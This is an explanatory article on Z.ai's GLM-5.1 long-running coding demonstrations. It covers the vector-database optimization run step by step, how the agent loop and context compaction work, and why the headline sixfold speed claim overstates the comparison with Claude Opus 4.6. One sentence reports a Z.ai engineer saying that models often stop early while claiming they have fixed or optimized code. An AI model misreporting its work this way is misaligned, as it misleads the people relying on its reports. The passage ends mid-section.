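# GLM-5.1's three long demonstration runs: a vector database, GPU kernels and a web desktop

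## GLM-5.1 and the purpose of the three runs

GLM-5.1 is a large language model for programming and other multi-step computer work. The Chinese company Z.ai released it on 7 April 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. With the release, Z.ai published results from three long coding runs in which the model worked without human help. GLM-5.1 sped up a vector database (a program that searches a large collection for the entries most similar to a query), rewrote machine-learning code to run faster on graphics processors (GPUs), and built a Linux-style desktop as a web application. Z.ai presented the runs as evidence that GLM-5.1 keeps making useful progress on a long task after earlier models have stalled.

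### The company and the model

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Beijing company that grew out of a research group in Tsinghua University's computer science department, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). It listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in early 2026. GLM stands for General Language Model, the subject of a 2021 paper. In the Conffab talk *Towards Long-Horizon Tasks*, Zixuan Li of Z.ai said that Zhilin Yang, who co-wrote the paper, later founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models now compete with GLM.

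GLM-5.1 is no longer the company's newest model. GLM-5.2 was out by the end of July 2026, and TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) covered GLM-5.3 in August.

VentureBeat's launch-day report, *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?*, gives the model's size as 754 billion parameters. Z.ai's repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, gives 744 billion for all three models in its title. The difference is too small to matter for the runs. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that its network contains many parallel sub-networks and activates only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). About 40 billion parameters are active at any moment, so each token takes much less computation than the total size suggests, although a machine running the model still has to hold all the parameters.

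The model can take into account up to 202,752 tokens of text at once. Z.ai and most others round this limit, called the context window, to 200,000. The MIT licence allows anyone to modify the model and use it commercially.

Little is known about how Z.ai trained GLM-5.1. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks*, the company had not published a technical report on the model or disclosed its training data or methods. The model appears to share the basic architecture of its predecessor, GLM-5, so the closest available description is the GLM-5 Team's paper *GLM-5* (2026). For GLM-5, the team built more than 10,000 practice environments from real software problems, each with tests that could check the model's answer automatically. GLM-5.1 may well have had more training of this kind, but nobody outside the company can trace a result in the three runs to a particular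 change in training.

### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To edit files or run programs, it needs a harness, which is software that carries out the model's requests and returns the results to it. The model and harness together make an agent. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by the American AI company Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop."

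Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, described the loop in detail in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, for instance to run a command and report the output. The harness executes any requested call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call.

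Take an invented example. A user asks an agent to speed up a program that counts the words in a large file.

1. The model requests the source code, and the harness returns it.
2. The model sends an edit that splits the file into four parts and counts them in parallel.
3. It requests a compile. The compiler reports a type error on line 40.
4. It corrects the line, compiles again without errors and runs the tests. Eleven pass, but one fails, because a word that straddles two parts counts twice.
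5. It moves each split to the nearest space and reruns the tests. All twelve pass, and the running time has dropped from 3.4 seconds to 1.1.

At this point the model could report success or look for another improvement. The three runs show what happens when it looks for another improvement several hundred times.

Z.ai counts turns and iterations throughout its results. In a turn, the model makes a tool call and reads the result, and tests often limit the number of turns. (Bolin uses "turn" to mean everything between a user's request and the final message.) In the vector database run, an iteration is one version of the program that the model submitted for benchmarking. The run's 655 iterations took more than 6,000 tool calls, or roughly nine each.

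The model can end the loop at any time by reporting that it has finished, which is a weakness for long work. Li complained in the Conffab talk that models often stop very early with a claim that they have fixed or optimized the code. A long run therefore needs a model that keeps requesting tools, or a harness that prompts it to continue. In the desktop run, Z.ai relied at least partly on the harness.

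### Working past the context window

Every tool call makes the prompt longer, since the harness adds both the request and its output. The full vector database run could not have fitted into GLM-5.1's context window, because 202,752 tokens spread across 6,000 tool calls leaves about 34 tokens per call, hardly enough for a compiler error. So a harness has to keep discarding material while retaining what the model needs to continue the work.

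The common method is compaction. When the conversation approaches the limit, the harness has the model summarize it, then starts a new context from the summary. OpenAI's Codex does this automatically past a set threshold. Anthropic also recommends a milder form, deleting the output of old tool calls, and describes two other techniques. An agent can write notes to a file and read them later, or it can hand a subtask to a second agent that works in its own window and returns only a short summary. These methods suit coding fairly well because the most important state is the program itself, which stays on disk for the model to reread.

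Z.ai had tested some of these methods on GLM-5, though on web research rather than code. The GLM-5 Team observed that accuracy fell substantially in very long contexts, for example beyond 100,000 tokens. They had the harness keep the tool results from the latest five rounds and replace each older one with a line saying it had been omitted. The harness kept all of the model's own reasoning and actions. This raised GLM-5's score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions that require searching the web, from 55.3% to 62.0%. When the harness also deleted the whole tool-call history each time the context passed 32,000 tokens, the score reached 75.9%.

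That fits Li's view that a large context window does not by itself make long tasks easy. He said that GLM-5.1 solves problems that some models with million-token windows cannot, and he credited the harness with keeping the model focused on its goal, without explaining how. The three runs therefore tested the model and harness together, and the same weights may produce different results in another harness.

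### The claim about plateaus

Z.ai presents GLM-5.1 as an answer to a weakness in earlier models, including its own. The *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* page says that those models "apply familiar techniques for quick initial gains, then plateau", and that giving them more time does not help. GLM-5.1 is supposed to remain productive over hundreds of rounds and thousands of tool calls. The company's official column, *GLM-5.1 Open Source* (2026), says of its eight-hour claim that it is easy to keep a model running that long but hard to make the eighth hour useful.

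The column also used the vector database to illustrate a productive long run. The model first tunes the settings of its current design. When the gains shrink, it uses the benchmark logs to find the bottleneck and switches to a structurally different design. Accuracy tends to dip after the switch and recover as the model adjusts the new version. Plotted against iterations, speed shows long, nearly flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, a pattern Z.ai calls a staircase.

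A curve of that shape for GLM-5.1 would support only half of the claim. Testing the other half, that earlier models level off, requires giving them the same task and budget. Z.ai did this with four models in its GPU run. GLM-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about 800 turns, Li said, while GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 kept improving. The comparison supports Z.ai's claim about the difference between GLM-5.1 and its predecessor, but the ability was not unique to GLM-5.1, since Opus 4.6 also had it and finished ahead.

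Z.ai was less consistent on whether length is good in itself. The company wrote on the repository page that "the longer it runs, the better the result." But in the Conffab talk, Li listed "the longer, the stronger" among the misconceptions about such models, and said he would prefer a model that reached the same improvement in five or ten runs to one that needed 800. Li's standard is more sensible. A long run is worth having when the model finds things late that it could not have found early, and the number of iterations doesn't show whether it did.

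### Three runs, from strong feedback to weak

An agent can revise its work only in response to what its tools return, and the three runs differ greatly in that feedback. Li divided long tasks into those with an objective goal, where a program can measure progress as a number, and those with a subjective goal, where somebody has to judge it. The database and GPU runs have objective goals, and the desktop run has a subjective one.

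The vector database task gave the clearest feedback of the three. Z.ai supplied a skeleton program in the Rust language, and the model had to fill in the missing parts and then raise the number of queries the database could answer per second. It had to keep recall, the share of the true nearest matches that a search returns, at 95% or more. The benchmark showed whether each change increased the speed within that limit. Z.ai reported a final speed of about 21,500 queries per second, roughly six times the best result it cited from a session of 50 turns.

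In the GPU run the signal was also numerical, but the model had a separate speedup to raise for each of 50 problems. The problems came from KernelBench Level 3, a benchmark of complete machine-learning programs written in the PyTorch library. The model had up to 1,200 turns per problem to write a faster version that produced the same outputs. Each problem ran in its own isolated container, so the model presumably had to rediscover any trick that had worked on an earlier one. Z.ai reported an average speedup of 3.6 times for GLM-5.1 and 4.2 times for Claude Opus 4.6. These averages are geometric means, calculated by multiplying the 50 speedups together and taking the 50th root.

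The desktop run had no numeric score. The model received a single prompt and no starter code, and after each round the harness had it review its own output and pick something to add or repair. Compilers and tests can catch a broken window or a crash, but they can't measure whether the desktop is complete, looks coherent or is pleasant to use. *GLM-5.1 Open Source* calls this feedback the weakest of the three runs and the area most in need of a breakthrough. Z.ai reports that after eight hours the model had produced a working desktop with applications including a file browser, a terminal, a text editor and games.

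The strength of the feedback affects how much each run can reveal about the model. When a benchmark scores every attempt, the harness can discard bad ideas, so a model with mediocre judgement may still improve its score if it produces enough varied proposals. In the desktop run, the model had to judge its proposals itself. Success there would therefore be more impressive, but it is also the hardest to confirm from outside, because there is no score to track over time or compare with another model's.

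Z.ai designed, ran and reported all three demonstrations. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* noted at the time of the release that the tests were internal and that no independent evaluations existed yet. The company chose which tasks to show and how long to let the model work, and it could leave out runs that went badly, though whether there were any is not public. Some of the figures also differ between the company's accounts. For example, the column says the vector database started at 3,108 queries per second, whereas Li said it climbed from about 6,500.

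## The vector database run: six changes of design

The vector database run has the fullest public record of the three, covering what GLM-5.1 changed and how much each change helped. The model began with a program that compared each query with every entry in the collection. By the end, the program compared each query with only a small part of the collection, mostly using low-precision numbers.

### Searching for near neighbours

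A vector database stores its entries as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Other software produces the vectors so that similar images or passages of text get similar numbers. To find the entries most like a query, the database measures how far the query's vector is from the stored ones and returns the closest.

The usual measure is ordinary geometric distance, which is calculated by subtracting the two vectors number by number, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. If vectors had only three numbers, a query at (2, 5, 1) would be at distance 1 from an entry at (3, 5, 1) and at distance 5 from an entry at (2, 9, 4).

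GLM-5.1 worked on SIFT-1M, a standard test collection of one million vectors with 128 numbers each. SIFT is an older method for describing small patches of an image by the directions in which brightness changes. Most applications now use neural network vectors, which are often several times longer, so SIFT-1M is a fairly light load by current standards.

The simplest search is a full scan, which measures the distance to all one million vectors and keeps the nearest. It never misses a neighbour, but each query takes 128 million subtractions and as many squarings. The processor also has to read the whole collection for every query. At the usual 32 bits (four bytes) per number, that is 512 bytes per vector and 512 megabytes in total. The arithmetic is so simple that the processor tends to spend more time waiting for data than computing. Most of the changes in the run therefore reduced the number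 of bytes the program had to read.

Practical databases usually use approximate search, which skips most of the collection and sometimes misses a true neighbour. If a search should return ten particular vectors and returns nine of them, its recall for that query is 90%. At 95% recall, a search misses an average of one true neighbour in every two such queries.

### The task and the outer loop

The task came from VectorDBBench, an open-source coding challenge that ranks programs by queries per second (QPS), subject to the 95% recall limit. The Rust skeleton already defines the web interface through which queries arrive, and the model gets tools to edit, compile, test and profile the code, as VentureBeat described. (Profiling means measuring which parts of a program take the time.)

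Under the standard rules a model has 50 turns, and the best result Z.ai cited under that limit was 3,547 QPS, by Claude Opus 4.6. For the long run Z.ai removed the limit. According to *GLM-5.1* (2026), a third-party summary of the company's launch post, the new set-up was modelled on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It worked as a loop around the usual agent loop:

1. The model edits, compiles, tests and profiles the program, with as many tool calls as it wants.
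2. It decides that a version is ready and submits it.
3. The benchmark measures the version's speed and recall.
4. The model reads the results, chooses what to try next and starts again.

GLM-5.1 went through this loop 655 times without a person choosing the changes or telling it when to submit. Lushbinary's *How GLM-5.1 Ran 6,000+ Tool Calls* (2026), a software consultancy's reading of Z.ai's material, describes an "outer optimization loop" that Z.ai built around the task. In a loop of that kind, the model does not decide whether to continue, because each submission leads to another iteration. The 655 iterations therefore show that GLM-5.1 could still find improvements late in a run, but they are weak evidence that it would have continued unprompted.

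### The record of the changes

The best source for the sequence is Z.ai's chart, which Zixuan Li showed in the Conffab talk. It plots the speed of the submissions by iteration and notes the important changes. The table follows those notes and takes the starting speed from Z.ai's column *GLM-5.1 Open Source*. The last two columns are calculated from the speeds. Time per query is one second divided by the QPS, so it reflects the whole machine's throughput, and a single query may take longer.

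| Change | Approximate iteration | QPS | Gain over previous row | Time per query (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | – | 3,108 | – | 322 |
| Clustered search, 16-bit numbers | 90 | 6,400 | 2.06× | 156 |
| One thread per query | 170 | 10,400 | 1.63× | 96 |
| 8-bit prescoring, 16-bit reranking | 240 | 13,400 | 1.29× | 75 |
| Shorter candidate lists | 320–350 | 15,500 | 1.16× | 65 |
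| Two-level routing | 320–350 | 18,400 | 1.19× | 54 |
| 8-bit routing | 470 | 20,300 | 1.10× | 49 |
| Early pruning | 570 | 21,500 | 1.06× | 47 |

The iteration numbers are approximate. Z.ai's launch material puts two of the changes at iterations 90 and 240, while a written description of the chart on the Conffab page puts them at about 75 and 250. That description also puts two-level routing slightly before the shorter candidate lists, which can't be right if the line tracks the best speed so far.

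The Decoder reported that Z.ai spoke of six structural changes, but the chart has seven labels. Lushbinary gets to six by merging 8-bit routing with early pruning. Leaving out the shorter candidate lists also gives six, since that change altered a setting, not the design. The second count better fits Z.ai's own distinction between tuning and structural change, but the company has published nothing that confirms either count.

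### Clustered search

The first large change replaced the full scan with an inverted file index (IVF). Before any queries arrive, the program groups nearby vectors into clusters. It typically does this with k-means, which picks centre points, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the centres barely move. For each centre, the program keeps a list of the vectors assigned to it.

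A search now has two steps, which *NLP-Powered Repository and Search Engine for Academic Papers* (2024) describes for Faiss, Meta's open-source library for vector search. The program first compares the query with the centres and picks the nearest few, then scans only the vectors on those centres' lists. The number of clusters it scans is called the number of probes. More probes improve recall, because the program finds more of the true neighbours, but make the search slower.

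Clustering can greatly reduce the number of distances a search computes. The SQLite project tested its own clustered index on the same million vectors, using 1,024 clusters, or about 977 vectors in each. A search that opens 20 clusters would compare the query with 1,024 centres and about 19,500 vectors, computing roughly 20,600 distances instead of the million needed for a full scan.

GLM-5.1 also halved the size of each vector, from 512 bytes to 256, by storing its numbers in 16 bits each. Storing numbers with fewer bits is a form of quantization, which saves storage, memory traffic and computation but loses some information, as the vector database project Zvec (2026) explains in *RaBitQ in Zvec*. This step probably loses nothing on SIFT-1M, because the dataset contains only whole numbers below 256, and the standard 16-bit format represents whole numbers up to 2,048 exactly.

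Together, the two measures cut the data read per query in the example from 512 megabytes to about 5.3, a factor of nearly 100. Yet the reported speed only doubled, from 3,108 to 6,400 QPS.

### What the starting speed implies

The small gain makes the starting figure look strange, and so does the read rate that figure implies. A plain full scan reads 512 megabytes per query, which at 3,108 queries per second comes to about 1.6 terabytes per second.

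Few servers can read main memory at 1.6 terabytes per second. A processor with twelve channels of DDR5-4800 memory, a common server configuration, has a theoretical maximum of about 460 gigabytes per second, and faster modules raise that to around 600. A GPU could read its memory that fast, but the program apparently ran on an ordinary processor, since Z.ai's notes on a later change mention VNNI, a set of instructions found in Intel and AMD chips. The scan would also have to process about 400 billion pairs of numbers per second, but a large server processor can do that.

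So the version that ran at 3,108 QPS was probably not a plain scan that reread the whole collection for each query. It may have handled queries in batches, comparing each block of vectors with many queries while the block was in the processor's cache, its fast on-chip memory. The machine may have had enough cache to hold much of the collection. Or the version may have used some other shortcut, and the full scan mentioned in Z.ai's chart may have come from a different point in the run. Z.ai's documentation page *GLM-5.1* calls the starting point the "initial production version", which suggests a program that already worked reasonably well.

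Any of these would help explain why clustering appeared to gain so little. It would have gained far more than a factor of two over a naive scan, so the table's first multiple reflects the quality of the starting version more than the value of IVF.

Memory bandwidth was no longer the main constraint on the clustered version. If each query read about 5.3 megabytes, as in the example, 6,400 queries per second would need only 34 gigabytes per second, a small part of what a server can deliver.

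### One thread per query

A thread is a sequence of instructions that the operating system can run on one processor core, so a program with many threads can use many cores at once. Before the next change, GLM-5.1's database used threads both to handle several queries at the same time and to split up the work of each query.

Such nesting creates a lot of overhead. On a machine with 32 cores, 32 simultaneous queries that each split into 32 parts produce 1,024 small tasks. The program has to hand out the tasks, wait for the slowest part of each query and merge the partial results. Tasks from different queries also keep pushing one another's data out of the cache.

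GLM-5.1 removed the inner level, so that one thread handled each query from start to finish while other threads handled other queries. Speed rose from 6,400 to 10,400 QPS, the second-largest gain of the run. The search did not change, so its answers should have stayed the same.

Dividing a query among threads makes sense when each query reads hundreds of megabytes. After the move to clusters, a query was a small job, and the overhead of dividing it outweighed the benefit. The model had to detect that a reasonable choice in the old design had become a bad one in the new design. A fixed list of optimizations, applied once each in a set order, could easily miss this. It is a good example of the late discoveries that long runs are supposed to make possible, though it came only about a quarter of the way through.

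### Rough scores first

Near iteration 240, the model split the scan of the clusters into two stages. The program keeps a second copy of the vectors with 8 bits per number, so each vector takes 128 bytes. In the first stage, it uses this copy to compute a rough distance for every vector in the chosen clusters. In the second stage, called reranking, it recomputes the distances of the most promising candidates from the 16-bit copy and puts them in their final order.

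In the earlier example of 19,500 vectors, a 16-bit scan reads about 5 megabytes. The two-stage version almost halves this, reading 2.5 megabytes for the rough scores and, with a shortlist of 200, another 51 kilobytes for the accurate ones. The database has to keep both copies in memory, which takes 384 bytes per vector, but this was a good trade because the challenge ranks programs by speed. Speed rose by 29% to 13,400 QPS.

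SIFT-1M suits this technique unusually well, again because its values are whole numbers below 256, which a single unsigned byte can hold exactly. The 8-bit copy could in principle have been as accurate as the original, making the reranking stage unnecessary. Z.ai describes the 8-bit stage as coarse and the 16-bit stage as accurate in its notes, so the model's conversion presumably lost some precision, perhaps because it rescaled the values to suit the processor's instructions. If so, GLM-5.1 built a sound general solution but may have overlooked a simpler one that this collection allowed. The second stage would be more useful on vectors from a neural network, whose values are rarely whole numbers.

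The two-stage design added a setting, the length of the shortlist. A long list protects recall, because a true neighbour with a poor rough score still gets checked again in the second stage. But the program has to maintain the list during the first stage and then fetch each candidate from a different place in memory, which is slower than reading a cluster from end to end. GLM-5.1 shortened the list, which raised throughput another 16%, to 15,500 QPS. A gain of that size suggests that the original list was longer than necessary.

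The more accurate the rough scores are, the shorter the list can be. *FaTRQ* (2026) studies search systems that keep their full-precision vectors on slower storage. With ordinary compressed scores, the search had to check up to 70 of the top 100 candidates at full precision to recover the true ten nearest with 99% probability, but 25 were enough with the paper's more refined scores. The compression in that experiment was much harsher than 8 bits per number, so GLM-5.1 could probably have checked fewer.

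### Choosing the clusters more cheaply

By this point the program scanned its clusters efficiently, so choosing which clusters to scan had become a larger part of the remaining work. Smaller clusters let a search target the right region more precisely and scan fewer vectors, but they also mean more centres to compare with every query.

GLM-5.1 eased the trade-off by grouping the clusters into super-clusters, each with its own centre. The program compares the query with these super-centres, keeps the nearest 33 super-clusters (the number given in Z.ai's chart) and compares the query only with the cluster centres inside them. If there were 4,096 clusters in 128 super-clusters of 32, a single-level search would compare the query with all 4,096 centres. The two-level search would make 128 comparisons with super-centres and 33 × 32 = 1,056 with cluster centres, or 1,184 in all, about 71% fewer.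 In the run, speed rose to 18,400 QPS.

Around iteration 470 the model applied 8-bit numbers to the centres and super-centres as well, with the help of VNNI. These instructions multiply many pairs of 8-bit numbers and add up the products in a single step. They suit distance calculations because the squared distance between a query q and a vector x can be written as

|q − x|² = |q|² + |x|² − 2(q · x)

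where q · x is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching numbers. The term |q|² is the same for every vector and doesn't affect their order, and the program can compute |x|² in advance. Only the dot product remains. A 512-bit processor register holds 64 numbers of 8 bits but only 16 of 32 bits, so a vector of 128 numbers fits into two registers where it once needed eight. The change brought the speed to 20,300 QPS.

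The last labelled change, near iteration 570, was early pruning, which gained 6%. Until then the program had opened about the same number of clusters for every query, even though some queries are harder than others. A query in the middle of a dense cluster probably has all its neighbours close by, while the neighbours of a query on the border between several clusters may be spread over all of them. GLM-5.1 added a check that drops unpromising clusters before the program scans their vectors. Z.ai's notes don't give the exact rule, but a natural one would drop any cluster whose centre is much farther from the query than the nearest centre.

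### Where the time went

The gains in the table were uneven. The average time per query dropped by 275 microseconds from the starting version to the final one. Clustering and the threading change account for about 226 of those microseconds, or 82%, and both came within roughly the first 170 iterations.

From iteration 170 onwards, the speed slightly more than doubled, from 10,400 to 21,500 QPS, which is a very valuable gain for anyone running such a database on the same hardware. The curve does look like a staircase, as Z.ai says, but over the last 300 or so iterations each labelled step was smaller than the one before it, and the speed rose only 17%, from 18,400 to 21,500 QPS. An ordinary engineering team might well have stopped at two-level routing.

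Most submissions brought no improvement. Li pointed to the many failed attempts on the chart and argued that long-horizon work requires the ability to fail a hundred times and still find a new strategy. The benchmark's clear scores made failed attempts easy to recognize, so they did little harm.

### Why recall kept falling

Many of the failures were versions with recall below 95%, and Z.ai marked these with red crosses on its chart. Lushbinary says they cluster around the big changes, which fits the dips Z.ai describes in the staircase.

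Nearly every change gave the search a new way to miss a neighbour:

- In clustered search, a neighbour may be in a cluster that the program doesn't open.
- In two-stage search, a neighbour may get a poor rough score and miss the shortlist. A shorter list makes this more likely.
- Two-level routing may discard the whole group that contains a neighbour's cluster.
- With 8-bit routing, small errors may put the centres in the wrong order, so that the program opens the wrong clusters.
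- Early pruning may drop a cluster that had a neighbour in it.

Unlike the other changes, the threading change affected which core did the work but did not change the calculation, so a drop in recall there would point to a bug or another edit in the same version.

The model restored recall by giving up some of the speed it had gained. Z.ai's chart shows one instance, after the switch to 8-bit routing, when GLM-5.1 slightly increased the number of clusters the program opened so that it would still include those ranked a little too low. The step's 10% gain is what was left after this correction. Changing other settings can have a similar effect, such as using a longer shortlist, more super-clusters or a more cautious pruning rule.

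Z.ai interprets this cycle of breaking and repairing as "a hallmark of effective optimization", but the scoring rules explain much of it more simply. The challenge gives no credit for recall above 95%, so the best strategy is to stay just above that limit and trade any extra recall for speed. A program already close to the limit will fall below it whenever the model adds another approximation. An automatic tuner with no understanding of the code would also produce failing versions. The better evidence of skill is that GLM-5.1 repeatedly kept a promising design after a failing first result and found settings that made it pass. A simpler optimizer that discards every failing version would have rejected several of these designs.

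Working so close to the limit also carries a small risk that recall will fall slightly below 95% on new queries. A value like 33 super-clusters looks finely tuned to the benchmark, and if the benchmark used the same queries every time, the settings may fit those queries slightly better than others. The drop would probably be a fraction of a percentage point, and a user could correct it by searching a few more clusters.

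### Familiar techniques, new combination

All the central techniques were in use before the run. *The Faiss library* (2024) lists clustered indexes among the library's standard types, both with uncompressed vectors and with scalar quantization, the number-by-number compression that GLM-5.1 used. Commercial databases also offer rough scoring followed by reranking. Zilliz's *1bit压缩+高召回,RaBitQ如何成为AI infra的embedding 量化最优解*, a Chinese-language article by the company behind the Milvus database, describes an index in Milvus 2.6 that combines clusters, a search on one-bit codes and an optional refinement stage. It reports four times the throughput on SIFT-1M with recall above 95%. SingleStore's *Vector Search with Matryoshka Embeddings* combines 16-bit vectors with a two-stage search and reports up to 6.6 times the throughput.

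The later steps also have precedents. Hierarchical clustering has sped up image search since the 2000s, and SPANN, an index that Microsoft researchers published in 2021, skips clusters whose centres are too far from the query relative to the nearest centre. In the Conffab talk, Li presented quantized routing and pruning as skills carried over from model training, but vector search already used both, so GLM-5.1 did not need to borrow them from another field.

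Li also called the strategies "completely different" from one another, which is too strong, because every labelled change after about iteration 90 improved the same clustered design. The main alternative is a graph index such as HNSW, which links each vector to some of its near neighbours and searches by following these links towards the query. Z.ai's column includes HNSW among the methods the task calls for, but no label on the chart mentions a graph. GLM-5.1 may have tried a graph index and dropped it, or it may never have left the first good design it found. In the same column, Z.ai lists leaving such local optima earlier as an unsolved problem.

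A graph can reach speeds of this order. *341x Faster*, by the developer bledden, describes tuning an HNSW database in Rust on SIFT-1M from 52 to 17,746 QPS. The hardware and the test were different, so the final speeds do not show which design is better. One of bledden's largest gains, a factor of more than 12, came from replacing a slow lookup structure with plain integer indexing, and others came from wider processor instructions and bug fixes. Like these changes, GLM-5.1's threading change kept the search method and reduced the time wasted around it.

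The model's contribution was therefore to select known techniques, write working Rust code for them, put them in a useful order and adjust their settings until the whole program passed. Performance engineers mostly do this kind of work, which is difficult because each technique changes which part of the program is slowest. The published sequence contains no new search algorithm.

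## What the sixfold figure compares

Z.ai's best-known claim about the vector database run is that GLM-5.1 reached roughly six times the previous best speed. Z.ai has also used two other baselines for the same run, which give multiples of 6.9 and 3.3. All three comparisons use the same final speed, 21,472 QPS before rounding.

| Baseline | QPS | Calculation | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best result within 50 turns | 3,547 | 21,472 ÷ 3,547 | 6.05 |
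| GLM-5.1's first working version | 3,108 | 21,472 ÷ 3,108 | 6.91 |
| Starting point in Zixuan Li's talk | about 6,500 | 21,472 ÷ 6,500 | 3.30 |

Only the comparison with Opus 4.6 involves another model. The 6.9 figure comes from *GLM-5.1 Open Source*, where Z.ai measured progress from the first version that GLM-5.1 delivered.

In the Conffab talk, Li described a rise from 6,500 to 21,500 QPS over 600 runs. But on his own chart, the program only got close to 6,500 QPS with the switch to clustered search, which was the largest single gain. He therefore seems to have measured the rise from after that switch rather than from the start of the run.

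The figure for the improvement over the whole run is therefore 6.9. The sixfold figure compares GLM-5.1's database with a program written by a different model, so it would be wrong to write that GLM-5.1 made its database six times faster.

### Fifty turns against 6,000 tool calls

The sixfold figure is a poor comparison of the models because Opus 4.6 was limited to 50 turns, while GLM-5.1 had no limit and made more than 6,000 tool calls. Z.ai did not hide the different budgets, and The Decoder pointed them out in its coverage of the release. But a reader who sees only "six times the previous best" could easily conclude that GLM-5.1 is a much stronger programmer.

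Suppose G is the speed that GLM-5.1 reaches under the standard 50-turn rules. The sixfold figure then splits into two factors:

21,472 ÷ 3,547 = (21,472 ÷ G) × (G ÷ 3,547)

The left-hand factor is GLM-5.1's gain from the longer run, and the right-hand factor is its advantage over Opus 4.6 on equal terms. Z.ai gives no value for G in its column or in Li's talk. If GLM-5.1 did take the 50-turn test, G can't be above 3,547, the record Opus 4.6 held. The right-hand factor would then be at most 1, and the longer run would account for the entire gain.

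The nearest available substitute for G is the first working version, at 3,108 QPS. Using it gives 6.91 × 0.88, which would put GLM-5.1 about 12% behind Opus 4.6. This estimate is rough because Z.ai has not said how many tool calls that version took, and GLM-5.1 did not need to perfect it before submitting.

Z.ai reports no unlimited-loop run for Opus 4.6, GLM-5 or any other model besides GLM-5.1. The Opus 4.6 run is the most important omission. If Opus 4.6 had also reached 20,000 QPS, the result would mostly show the effect of a long budget, whereas if it had stalled at 6,000, Z.ai would have a strong case that GLM-5.1 itself made the difference.

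There are some reasons to expect that Opus 4.6 would have gone well past 3,547. In Z.ai's own GPU test, it kept improving for longer than GLM-5 and finished ahead of GLM-5.1. In a Hacker News thread on the launch, a user called minimaxir reported asking Opus 4.6 to write benchmarks for a program and then beat them repeatedly, which made already fast Rust code up to six times faster with all tests still passing. This is one user's experience with other programs, so it shows only that Opus 4.6 could do this kind of work.

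GLM-5.1 had more feedback as well as more turns. It received an official speed and recall after every submission, whereas under the standard rules, according to Lushbinary, the benchmark scores the final result. A model with 50 turns can write its own tests, but it has good reason to leave a margin above 95% recall in case those tests are slightly off. GLM-5.1 could submit a version that failed, see its exact recall and adjust. Some of the sixfold gain may come from this extra feedback, but the published results aren't enough to separate its effect from that of the additional turns.

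### Progress or ranking

Z.ai could reasonably reply that it never meant the run as a ranking. According to Lushbinary, the question was whether the 50-turn budget was holding models back or whether they had stopped finding improvements by then. Removing the limit is enough to answer that for GLM-5.1. The model kept finding improvements for hundreds of iterations, so 50 turns were clearly too few for it.

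This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it makes the Opus 4.6 figure largely irrelevant. A test of continued progress should compare GLM-5.1 with its own earlier versions, which gives the 6.9, or better, show the whole curve, as Z.ai did. The 3,547 mainly indicates what a strong model could do in a short session. GLM-5.1 had passed it by the switch to clustered search at the latest. If its tool calls were spread evenly over the run, it had made about 800 by then, 16 times the standard budget.

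The defence also does not cover Z.ai's broader claim that earlier models plateau. The evidence for that claim comes from the GPU run, since Z.ai has published no other model's curve for the vector database.

### A benchmark with a confusing name

The name VectorDBBench makes the result harder to check because a better-known project shares it. Zilliz's *VectorDBBench*, now called VDBBench, compares the performance and cost of finished databases and cloud services. It supports more than 30 vector databases and search systems. *Announcing VDBBench 1.0* reports that Zilliz retested products such as Milvus, Pinecone and OpenSearch with their recommended settings.

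Z.ai's task is almost certainly separate from Zilliz's leaderboard. The third-party launch summary *GLM-5.1* describes a challenge that ranks databases written by language models. Zilliz ranks products that people can buy or install, so a speed of 21,472 QPS doesn't give GLM-5.1's program a place on its leaderboard.

The summary calls the challenge open source, but its repository is hard to find, partly because searches for the name lead to Zilliz. Neither Z.ai's column nor Li's talk names the author of the challenge, the test machine or the number of processor cores. The 3,547 QPS was the best result that Z.ai cited in April 2026, but it may no longer be the record because newer models have had months to beat it.

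SQLite's developers needed only a few details to properly document a test of their own vector index on the same collection. They name the processor (an AMD 5950X), the software version, the use of several threads and the index settings, and they give separate results for searches that return 1, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 300 neighbours. Z.ai's accounts leave out the number of neighbours too, although finding 95% of the nearest 100 vectors takes more work than finding 95% of the nearest ten.

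### Human-directed work on the same vectors

SIFT-1M has been a standard test for years, so there is plenty of human work to compare with GLM-5.1's. The Rust index by bledden looks like the closest match, with a headline speed of 17,746 QPS. But it reached that speed at a recall of only 78.6%, well below the challenge's 95% minimum, which means it missed about two of every ten true neighbours.

A graph index like bledden's has a setting, usually called ef, for the number of candidates the search keeps while it follows links towards the query. With few candidates the search ends quickly and misses more neighbours. bledden published results for several values, and the spread is large:

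| Program | Recall | QPS | Threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| bledden's index, ef = 10 | 78.6% | 17,746 | 1 |
| bledden's index, interpolated | about 95% | about 7,700 | 1 |
| bledden's index, ef = 50 | 97.7% | 5,735 | 1 |
| bledden's index, ef = 100 | 99.5% | 3,217 | 1 |
| hnswlib, interpolated | about 95% | about 5,500 | 1 |
| ScaNN, interpolated | about 95% | about 5,400 | 1 |
| GLM-5.1's database | at least 95% | 21,472 | several, number unpublished |

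hnswlib is the reference version of the HNSW graph method, and ScaNN is Google's vector search library. bledden estimated their speeds from the published curves of ANN-Benchmarks, a long-running public comparison of approximate search programs, so they are approximate and second-hand. bledden's own entry was still awaiting an official test.

The same caution about baselines applies to bledden's headline 341-fold gain, which compares the speed at 78.6% recall with a starting speed of 52 QPS at 99% recall. At nearly equal recall, the gain was 62-fold, from 52 to 3,217 QPS. That is still far more than GLM-5.1's 6.9-fold gain, but bledden began with a very inefficient program, and a large multiple often reflects the starting point more than the skill of whoever did the optimizing.

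### Why the speeds can't be ranked

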